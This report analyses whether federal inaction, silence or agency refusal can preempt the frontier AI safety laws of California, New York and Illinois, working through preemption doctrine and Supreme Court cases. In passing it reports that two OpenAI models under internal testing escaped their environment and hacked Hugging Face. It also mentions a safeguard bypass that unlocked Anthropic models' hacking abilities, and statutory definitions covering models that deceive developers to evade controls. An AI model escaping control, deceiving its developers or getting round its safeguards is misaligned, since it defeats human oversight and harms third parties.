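# Can Federal Inaction Lawfully Preempt State AI Safety Laws?

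## How federal law displaces state law, and which state AI safety laws are at stake

Congress and state legislatures can both make law on the same subject, and their laws sometimes conflict. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution. If a state rule is preempted, companies may disregard it and courts will not enforce it.

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the Illinois law also requires a yearly outside audit. Congress has passed no comparable statute, but parts of the federal government have tried to stop the states. Preemption usually involves a federal rule that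 displaces a state rule. Here the federal preference is for few rules or none, so it is not obvious what a judge could enforce against a state.

### The Supremacy Clause and the kinds of preemption

Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their own state's law is contrary. Judges have had to work out when a state law is contrary to a federal one. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, sorts the Supreme Court's answers into express preemption and two implied forms, field preemption and conflict preemption.

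Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly bars states from regulating some matter. Disputes are then about how much the text covers. If Congress barred states from requiring AI developers to report safety incidents, a developer in San Francisco could stop sending those reports to California the day the statute took effect.

Field preemption does not require an explicit statement from Congress. Courts infer it where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state law, or where the federal interest in a subject is dominant enough to exclude state law. The Supreme Court has found that federal law occupies the fields of alien registration, nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. If a federal commission licensed every large training run, inspected every data center and wrote every safety test, a developer could argue that it did not have to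 comply with a state licensing board's rules, even if they matched the federal ones.

Conflict preemption covers two situations. The first is when obeying both federal and state law is impossible. For example, a developer under a federal order to keep a model's security flaw secret for thirty days could not also obey a state law requiring it to publish the flaw within three. Adkins and colleagues describe rulings in which the Court found compliance impossible even though the company could have asked federal regulators for permission to follow state law, or could have stopped selling the product. So a state could not count on defending its AI law by arguing that the developer could withdraw its model. The second situation is when state law is an obstacle to a federal purpose. If Congress let developers choose among several testing methods in order to learn which worked best, a state law requiring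 one of them would be vulnerable to preemption, even though a developer could easily obey both laws.

The categories overlap. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a car safety case, the Court held that a federal scheme displaced state-law claims by implication even though the statute's express preemption clause did not cover them. Congress therefore cannot be sure that a narrow preemption clause will keep courts from finding broader preemption.

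### The presumption against preemption

For every kind of preemption, the Court treats the purpose of Congress as decisive and looks for it mainly in the statute's text. Where that purpose is doubtful, the presumption against preemption may decide the case. Under this presumption, which the Court stated in *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), judges assume that a federal statute does not supersede the states' historic police powers "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress." Police powers are a state's general authority to govern for the health, safety and welfare of its people. A law requiring a company to report an event that could kill people falls well within that authority, and a state attorney general defending one of the AI laws would probably begin with the presumption.

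It is harder to tell how much the presumption would help, because the Court has applied it erratically. Adkins and colleagues list seven decisions between 2000 and 2013 that found state law preempted without relying on the presumption. In one of them, *United States v. Locke* (2000), a case about state shipping rules, the Court held that no presumption applies where the federal government has a long and significant regulatory presence. Nine years later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court applied the presumption to drug labeling, which federal officials had regulated for decades. Federal and state governments have hardly regulated the training of frontier models, so an opponent of the state laws who wanted to rely on *Locke* would have to point to the history of federal regulation in related subjects, such as export control or national security.

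The presumption is weakest in express-preemption cases. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court indicated that the presumption has no role where Congress has written a preemption clause, and that judges should focus on the clause's plain wording. Several federal appeals courts have since dropped the presumption in express-preemption cases, while one has kept it for areas that states have historically regulated.

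Whether courts apply the presumption against preemption to express clauses matters for AI, because a congressional ban on state AI laws would be an express clause. Suppose the ban bars states from regulating the development of AI models, and a state has a law protecting employees who report dangers at an AI company. It is arguable whether that law regulates development. If a court applies the presumption and finds both readings plausible, it will choose the one that saves the state law. A court that has abandoned the presumption will choose the reading that better fits the words, without favoring the state.

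Congress can also set its own standard, either as a floor, which lets states demand more, or as a ceiling, which does not. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. Illinois allows only 72 hours. A developer would still have to meet the Illinois deadline if the federal one were a floor, but could take the full 15 days if it were a ceiling. Statutes do not always specify which they set, and courts sometimes infer a ceiling from the purposes of a federal scheme, which is a common form of obstacle preemption.

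### What the three state laws require

California was the first state to legislate, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. This report uses the text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a rewrite with legislators. The governor signed that rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, printed in January as S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed the original article and substituted one very close to California's law. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same ten sections. Illinois became the third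 state to enact such a law, and the first to require audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The enacted text of SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
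| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination, or after facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours after facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline where there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
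| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

California's effective date follows from the state's usual rule for new statutes. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a bill without an urgency clause or a date of its own takes effect on the January 1 after it is signed. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in effect, and the other two take effect within weeks.

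All three use the same thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or starts to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A business that only licenses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

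Only a handful of models currently pass the computing threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm reads the statutes as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the company is, which would include every major developer in the world. New York's law is the most explicit about its reach, with a section that limits it to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

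Each state's central requirement is that large developers write, publish and comply with a safety framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) from theft. The California Legislature let each developer choose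 its own thresholds and precautions, but a developer that fails to follow its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

The laws also require developers to disclose information. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model's uses and restrictions by the time it releases the model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers or violations. None of the three laws lets an official block a model because it is unsafe, but New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current filing on its ownership and contacts. The penalty is $1,000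 for each day without one.

Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also publish the basic report and disclose incidents. But the main penalty section in all three statutes applies only to large frontier developers. If a smaller developer ignored its reporting duty, the attorney general would have to use another law against it.

The incident reporting rules in SB 53, California's AI safety law, are narrower than they sound. A "critical safety incident" means unauthorized access to model weights that causes death or bodily injury, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their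 test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger California's disclosure rules, and that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked for amendments to cover models still in training or evaluation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also considers the gap a mistake. New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition, so their shorter reporting deadlines would not have closed the gap.

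The audit requirement sets Illinois apart. Starting in 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted material and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it departed from its duties, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit tests compliance with the framework and disclosure duties, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

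Illinois's 2028 date applies only to the framework and the audit, so transparency reports and incident reports are due from January 1, 2027. A large developer's transparency report must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not yet require, though a company subject to California's law should already have such a framework.

The state laws also provide for possible federal action. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard then satisfies the state reporting duty by following it, and violates state law if it doesn't. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer. New York has the same arrangement, but requires that the state receive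 copies of the reports at the same time as federal authorities. Illinois goes further. Its agency must designate qualifying federal standards, and a developer that meets one can satisfy the whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires comparable independent audits. If there is no federal standard to designate, the state duties continue.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer, or "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law." The second limit would apply even if the statute omitted it, and the statute does not specify when preemption occurs.

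California's rules are still changing. In addition to SB 53, the state enacted AB 1405 and SB 813 in 2026, which create a state-recognized framework for AI auditing and independent verification organizations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since proposed a bill to slow AI development, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes as setting "speed limits." Such a law would restrict developers much more than a duty to publish documents, and a preemption challenge to it could end differently.

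### Five things called federal inaction

"Federal inaction" can refer to at least five different events. They differ in who made the decision and whether it produced any legal text, and each has a different legal force. People who complain about federal inaction tend to treat these events as one thing, as do those who argue that Washington has deliberately chosen a light touch. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, for example, he complained that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," the Daily Herald reported.

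- Congress says nothing. No federal statute requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or undergo audits, and bills on the subject, such as the FRONTIER Act, have not passed. Congress may have decided against acting, failed to agree, or never reached a vote.

- An agency declines to regulate. Congress has given the agency power over a subject, and its officials decide not to issue a rule. They may publish reasons, for example that a mandatory test for AI models would do more harm than good, or they may simply leave the matter alone.

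- An agency gives up its authority. Its officials conclude that the statute does not give them the power in question, or they reclassify an activity so that it falls outside their control. An agency that declines to regulate could issue a rule next year under the same power, whereas here the agency disclaims the power itself.

- The President announces a policy of non-regulation. Executive Order 14365, which called for a minimally burdensome national approach to AI, is the main example. Less formal signals count here too, such as the meeting in late September 2026 at which, as WilmerHale recount, AI company executives joined President Trump in endorsing industry self-regulation.

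- Congress bars state law and supplies no standard. States must stop regulating, and no federal duty takes the place of theirs. Congress came near to this in 2025 with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers would experience such a ban as an absence of regulation, but Congress would have had to pass a statute to bring it about.

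## When Congress says nothing: silence and field preemption

Congress has not passed a statute on AI incident reports, so a developer that wanted to stop California from enforcing SB 53 would have to argue that Congress's inaction is itself a federal policy of leaving frontier AI to the market, which bars California from stepping in. Oil companies made much the same argument about gasoline prices in the 1980s, and every justice who took part in the case rejected it.

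### Why a missing statute preempts nothing

In 1973, during an oil embargo, Congress required the President to regulate the price and allocation of petroleum products, and expressly preempted state rules that conflicted with the President's. Two years later it provided for gradual decontrol, and the President's authority expired on September 30, 1981. Puerto Rico had suspended its own price rules in the meantime. In 1986 it taxed oil refiners, and its consumer agency forbade wholesalers to pass the tax on to retailers, capped their profit margins and required 15 days' notice of price increases. Oil companies sued, arguing that Congress had taken over petroleum pricing in 1973 and never given it back. They said decontrol had merely replaced federal price rules with a federally mandated free market. Two lower courts agreed that federal law preempted the rules.

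The Supreme Court reversed in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.* (1988). Justice Scalia accepted that Congress may mandate a free market and bar states from interfering with it, but held that Congress must do so clearly. The companies had no text to rely on, because the President's powers had lapsed and the preemption clause covered only conflicts with regulations that no longer existed. They had only legislative history suggesting that Congress had approved of a free market, and Scalia wrote that "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws." He concluded that there is "no federal preemption *in vacuo*", meaning without a constitutional provision or a federal statute behind it.

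The federal government had supported Puerto Rico. Its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* includes the heading "Only an operative federal statute can preempt state law." The government's lawyers also wrote that repealing the price controls had not left behind "a preemptive grin without a statutory cat," an image Scalia borrowed for the end of the opinion.

An AI developer would have a weaker case than the oil companies did. The oil companies could at least show that Congress had once regulated their prices in detail, expressly preempted the states, and then chosen to decontrol. Congress has never regulated the safety practices of frontier developers, so no earlier scheme exists that might still preempt state law. The phrase "constitutional provision" does leave room for another argument, since courts sometimes strike down state laws under the Commerce Clause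 when Congress has been silent, but that is a separate doctrine with its own tests.

The rule still holds. The Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) concerned the largest known uranium deposit in the country, which lies under private land in Virginia, where uranium mining is banned. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulate almost everything that happens to uranium after it leaves the ground. Virginia Uranium argued that the Act therefore barred the state from regulating mining out of concern about radiation. It also argued that it could mine as it liked because the Commission had no rules on mining private land.

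Virginia Uranium lost, six votes to three. The Supreme Court produced no majority opinion, but all nine justices accepted that the Atomic Energy Act does not preempt the field of uranium mining safety. Chief Justice Roberts and two others dissented because they thought a state could not use a mining ban to indirectly regulate the milling of ore and the storage of waste, which the Act does reserve to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, found it "more than a little unlikely" that Congress had meant to leave both governments unable to regulate so hazardous an activity. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the other three in the majority, thought it hard to see why federal law would preempt state rules on a subject that Congress had left unregulated, whatever the state's reasons. Gorsuch also objected to striking down state laws as obstacles to purposes that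 Congress never enacted. Ginsburg's group declined to join that part of his opinion, so it is not binding.

The following year, a majority restated the basic rule in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Kansas had convicted three men of identity theft and related crimes for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms. The men, who were not authorized to work in the United States, argued that federal immigration law left such cases to federal officials. Justice Alito's majority opinion repeated the line from *Isla Petroleum* and required any preempting right or restriction to come from the Constitution or a valid federal statute (treaties also count). The possibility that state prosecutions might upset federal enforcement priorities was not enough, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to laws, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers." According to a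 SCOTUSblog commentary, this appears to reject or limit part of the reasoning in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), where the Court had given weight to federal enforcement policy.

### When Congress leaves conduct alone on purpose

A developer's lawyers would quote real authority on the other side. In the best-known sentence, from *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court wrote that a federal decision to forgo regulation "may imply an authoritative federal determination that the area is best left unregulated," and that it would then preempt as strongly as a decision to regulate.

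The sentence did not help the power cooperative that relied on it. The cooperative objected when Arkansas began to regulate the wholesale rates it charged its 17 member cooperatives. The Federal Power Commission had decided in 1967 that it had no jurisdiction over such rates, so no government had been regulating them in the usual way. The Court let Arkansas proceed because Congress had passed the Federal Power Act in 1935 to fill a regulatory gap, "not to perpetuate one," and the Commission had never decided that the rates ought to go unregulated. Since the state won, the sentence is dictum, a remark unnecessary to the decision. In *Isla Petroleum*, Scalia wrote that the Court had obviously not meant it "in an unqualified sense," because otherwise any deliberate federal inaction could preempt.

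*Machinists v. Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission* (1976) is harder for a state to explain away, because the state lost. During contract negotiations, union members refused to work overtime. The National Labor Relations Act neither protected nor prohibited that tactic, and federal labor officials dismissed the employer's complaint. The employer then went to Wisconsin's labor commission, which ordered the union to stop. The Supreme Court held that Wisconsin had no power to do so, because Congress had outlawed certain economic weapons in labor disputes and intended to leave the use of others "to be controlled by the free play of economic forces." The majority overruled a 1949 decision which had reasoned that a state must be able to govern such conduct because otherwise nobody would. A state law can therefore be preempted even when that leaves the conduct unregulated.

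*Transcontinental Gas Pipe Line Corp. v. State Oil and Gas Board of Mississippi* (1986) seems even closer to the deregulation argument. An interstate pipeline company had contracts with some of the owners of a Mississippi gas pool. When demand fell in 1982, it stopped buying from the owners without contracts. The state board ordered it to buy from all the owners in proportion to their shares. The Supreme Court had struck down a nearly identical Kansas order in 1963. But in 1978 Congress had removed this kind of gas from the federal energy regulator's price controls, and Mississippi argued that this left states free to act. The Court disagreed, five to four. It reasoned that Congress had lifted the controls so that the market would set supply and price, and that the state's order undercut that decision.

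In both cases, though, the preemptive intent came from a federal statute. The labor statute regulated bargaining in detail, prohibiting some tactics and protecting others, so a state that banned another tactic changed the balance Congress had struck. The 1978 gas statute left a comprehensive federal scheme in force and extended federal authority to the market within states. Scalia used the gas case in *Isla Petroleum* to explain that where a comprehensive scheme intentionally leaves part of its field uncontrolled, a court may infer preemption "not from federal inaction alone, but from inaction joined with action." But in *Northwest Central Pipeline Corp. v. State Corporation Commission of Kansas* (1989), the Supreme Court distinguished *Transcontinental* and refused to find field preemption merely because a state's rule for gas producers might raise interstate purchasers' costs.

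Congress has enacted nothing on frontier AI that resembles the labor or gas statutes. But a future Congress could unintentionally invite a *Transcontinental* argument by regulating only part of the field, which could endanger state laws more than not regulating at all. For example, it might set up detailed federal testing of released models but exempt models that a company uses only internally. A developer could then argue that Congress deliberately left internal use unregulated, and that California may not demand the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that SB 53 now requires.

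### How courts decide whether federal law occupies a field

The two grounds for field preemption, pervasive federal regulation and a dominant federal interest, come from *Rice*, the 1947 case that also stated the presumption against preemption. The Court restated them in *Arizona*, as Adkins and colleagues note. Before applying either ground, a court has to define the field, and its definition can determine whether a state law falls within it. SB 53 plainly falls within "the safety of frontier AI," but much less clearly within "the export of sensitive technology."

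In *Arizona*, the Court held that federal law occupied the field of registering noncitizens. Congress had created a single comprehensive system for keeping track of noncitizens in the country, so a state could not add its own registration rules, even helpful ones. In *Garcia*, by contrast, the defendants argued that federal law occupied the field of fraud on the federal system for verifying that employees may work, and then broadened the field to anything "relating to" that system. The Supreme Court rejected both versions because the tax forms at issue served a different function from the verification form, even though workers filled them out at about the same time.

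*Arizona* also struck down a state law that made it a crime to work without authorization. A developer might cite this as preemption by omission, since federal law did not make such work a crime. The *Garcia* majority explained that holding more narrowly. Congress had passed a detailed statute on unauthorized employment, and the Court inferred that Congress had deliberately chosen not to impose criminal penalties on the workers. In effect, the statute gave them a right to be free of those penalties that Arizona had tried to take away.

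A state's purpose can also matter. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, which was to last until the federal government approved a technology for disposing of nuclear waste. The Court held that federal law occupies the whole field of nuclear safety, but it unanimously upheld the moratorium because the state's reasons were economic. Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* approved of the result but criticized the Court for giving so little guidance on preemption.

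The AI laws could not survive in the same way. All three states define the central duties in terms of catastrophic risk, so they could not plausibly describe the purpose as economic. If federal law occupied the field of frontier AI safety, these statutes would clearly fall within it. The states therefore have to argue that it has not done so.

### Three federal statutes that touch frontier AI

Federal officials have made the most forceful use of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the Commerce Department to require licenses for exports of sensitive technology. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's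 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), public reports linked the order to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards and reaching their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

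For eighteen days, a federal official controlled access to two frontier models far more tightly than any state has tried to. This is the best evidence a developer could offer that the federal government occupies the field, but it has several weaknesses.

Commerce may not have had the authority to issue the Anthropic letter. Letters of this type normally concern particular buyers, such as Chinese firms acquiring chip equipment, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence users in listed countries, yet it restricted foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is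 a considerable stretch, since a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could answer that access still gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on enough replies. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded Commerce's statutory authority. If it did, it could not preempt anything, because under *Garcia* the restriction must rest on a valid statute.

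Even a lawful directive would have been a poor basis for field preemption. It applied to one company and lasted less than three weeks, which is hardly pervasive regulation. It also served a different purpose from SB 53. Export law governs who may receive a technology, whereas California's reporting rule governs what a developer must tell the state after something has gone wrong. In the Fable episode, the federal government shut off access for foreigners worldwide, but public accounts of the safeguard bypass don't suggest a theft of weights that injured someone, or any other event that SB 53 defines as a critical safety incident. On those facts, SB 53 would not have required a report.

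Federal export controls and a state reporting duty could still conflict in a particular case. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a developer might need a license before sending a technical incident report to a state office where a foreign national would read it. A court could resolve the conflict over that report by excusing the developer from disclosing the controlled details, and the reporting duty would otherwise survive.

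A developer would probably do better to argue that the federal interest is dominant than that federal rules are pervasive. The state laws address risks that include biological weapons and large cyberattacks, which are national security matters on any view, and the June directive shows that federal officials regard them that way. But that interest alone falls well short of establishing field preemption. In *Arizona*, the federal interest in foreign affairs came with a comprehensive registration statute. A court that relied on national security alone would be "invoking some brooding federal interest," which Gorsuch warned against in *Virginia Uranium* in a phrase the *Garcia* majority later quoted.

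The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to SB 53's subject. It lets the President put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and authorizes the government to collect information about industrial capacity. In October 2023 President Biden used that authority in Executive Order 14110, directing Commerce to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the three states later adopted. The reports were to cover training plans, the protection of model weights and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

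While that order was in force, a developer could have pointed to a federal reporting program on the same subject. It would still have had trouble showing that the program excluded state reports, since nothing in the Act reserves information about industry to the federal government. Now that the order is gone, a developer is in the same position as the oil companies in *Isla Petroleum* after price controls expired. The Act does protect companies from liability for acts that result from complying with federal orders under it, but that could displace a state penalty only if a federal order caused the violation.

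The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is the easiest of the three to rule out as a source of field preemption. It coordinates federal research, funds research institutes and advisory bodies, and directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Because it imposes no safety duties on private developers, it cannot have regulated them so thoroughly that states have no room left to do so.

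So none of these statutes, alone or together, occupies the field of SB 53's incident reporting. Even the Atomic Energy Act, which is pervasive, did not preempt the state law in *Virginia Uranium*, because that law regulated an activity outside the federal agency's authority.

### What failed bills prove about Congress

Since the enacted statutes offer so little, both sides are tempted to cite bills that Congress did not pass. An opponent of the state laws could say that Congress considered safety rules for frontier developers, as in the FRONTIER Act, and decided against them. A state attorney general could answer with the Senate's near-unanimous vote in 2025 against the proposed moratorium, which looks like a decision to let states regulate.

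Neither argument has much legal force. A bill's failure does not reveal what Congress wanted, since some of its opponents may have preferred a stronger one. Even if every member had opposed federal safety rules, that opposition would be an unenacted desire of the kind Scalia dismissed in *Isla Petroleum*. A policy has to pass both houses and go to the President to become supreme law. The Senate's vote on the moratorium was not a law either, so it gives states no immunity from some other preemptive statute. States don't need that immunity for their laws to stand, as long as no federal law displaces them.

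Unenacted bills have a more modest use as evidence of what existing statutes mean. Mayer Brown points to the Remote Access Security Act, which was pending at the time of the Anthropic directive and would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology. The law firm reads the bill as a legislative judgment that Commerce lacked that power. The bill is reasonable evidence of this, particularly since Commerce took the same view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm a power that an agency already has.

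### Glicksman's criteria

Glicksman, in *Nothing is Real* (2007), offers the fullest proposal for when federal inaction should preempt state law. Glicksman developed it for state climate laws, at a time when states were regulating and the federal government was not. The proposal responds to the worry that preemption by inaction may leave a problem with no regulator. *Federal Preemption by Inaction* (2008), in a volume Buzbee edited, treats this danger as the distinctive feature of such cases. Jonathan Nash later called the result "null preemption."

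Glicksman advises that if Congress chooses not to regulate, it should leave states free to do so unless state regulation would inappropriately harm other states or federal policy works best with no regulation at all. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws in effect invoke both exceptions when they argue that California's rules burden companies nationwide and that the industry will innovate faster if left alone. Whether they are right is a policy question that Glicksman's proposal leaves to Congress.

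The criteria are stricter for courts. Where there is no federal regulation, judges should never treat a conflict of policies as evidence that Congress has occupied a field. They should find implied preemption only if Congress has explicitly given an agency the power to preempt state law that subverts federal goals, and the agency has exercised that power clearly and persuasively. They should never find implied preemption where the federal body has no jurisdiction over the activity, and they should not defer to an agency's own view of what federal law preempts.

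Read strictly, these criteria are hard to reconcile with *Machinists*, where the Court protected unregulated conduct even though Congress had given no agency explicit power to preempt. They are recommendations that the Supreme Court has not adopted. The difference hardly matters for SB 53 at present, because no federal statute gives an agency explicit power to preempt state reporting rules for frontier developers. A preemption claim based on federal inaction would therefore fail both Glicksman's test and the Court's more permissive one.

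## When a federal agency decides not to regulate

A federal agency's refusal to regulate is a stronger basis for preemption than silence from Congress. Congress has already given the agency power over the subject, so the refusal may be an exercise of that power, backed by the kind of federal statute that *Isla Petroleum* requires. Since the 1970s, companies have repeatedly argued in the Supreme Court that a state may not require a safety measure that federal officials chose not to require, but they have usually lost.

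### Six cases from 1978 to 2011

In 1975 Washington State passed a law to prevent oil spills in Puget Sound. It banned tankers above 125,000 deadweight tons and required those between 40,000 and 125,000 tons to have either certain safety features, such as double bottoms, or a tug escort. A federal statute already let the Coast Guard control ship traffic, including by limiting vessel size. The Coast Guard had used that power in Puget Sound, for example by letting only one ship above 70,000 tons through a narrow strait at a time, but it had set no maximum size.

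In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down Washington's ban on large tankers. The majority thought the Coast Guard had considered the dangers of these ships and settled on narrower rules, so its failure to go further "takes on the character of a ruling that no such regulation is appropriate." Three justices dissented on this point because they saw little evidence that the Coast Guard had made that judgment. The Court upheld Washington's tug requirement because the Coast Guard was still considering whether to require tugs itself. Washington could keep its rule until the Coast Guard decided.

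*Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995) involved a gap in federal regulation that the agency had not chosen. Two tractor-trailers in Georgia had braked suddenly and jackknifed, killing one oncoming driver and permanently disabling another. The lawsuits blamed the manufacturers for not fitting antilock brakes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had adopted a standard in the 1970s that in effect required such brakes, but an appeals court suspended it in 1978, and the agency had not replaced it. The manufacturers argued that this absence of regulation was itself a form of regulation. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The gap came from a court ruling, and the agency had never decided that trucks should be free from state rules on braking, so there was no federal policy on antilock brakes for the lawsuits to frustrate.

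The one clear victory for a company is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and sued Honda for not installing an airbag. For that model year, the Department of Transportation required automatic protection in only a tenth of each manufacturer's new cars, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices, such as automatic seat belts. The department had considered requiring airbags in every car at once but rejected the idea because it wanted a mix of devices on the road to compare and feared a public backlash. Five justices held that a verdict for Geier would defeat this plan, since it would mean that every similar car should have had an airbag. The department had also put its choice into a binding regulation.

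An ordinary refusal to regulate has much less effect on state law, as *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) shows. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat, and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the manufacturer for selling the engine without a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards for about two years and decided in 1990 not to require them. It said the available data did not support a regulation, and it had found no guard that suited every kind of boat. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. The Coast Guard's decision was deliberate, but it was only a decision not to impose a nationwide requirement on the evidence it had, so the law on propeller guards stayed as it was before the study.

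In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the agency did express a view about state law. Diana Levine lost an arm after a Vermont clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method, and a jury found the manufacturer's warning inadequate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label, and had said in the preamble to a 2006 regulation that lawsuits like Levine's interfered with its work. The Supreme Court gave the preamble no weight because the FDA had reversed its earlier position without a reasonable explanation and had not given states a chance to comment. The FDA also had not rejected a stronger warning about this method of injection, which the manufacturer could have added without waiting for permission. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), another drug-labeling case, the Court held more explicitly that only agency actions carrying the force of law can preempt state law.

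In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), all eight participating justices let a family sue over a seat belt that federal regulation allowed. Thanh Williamson had died in a collision while sitting in a minivan's middle-row aisle seat, which had only a lap belt. A later version of the regulation at issue in *Geier* let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. Unlike in *Geier*, the department was not trying to preserve the manufacturers' choice. It thought shoulder belts were safer but doubted that they were worth the cost in those seats. Justice Breyer, who wrote both opinions, pointed out that if every such judgment about cost barred stricter state rules, federal minimum standards would routinely turn into maximums.

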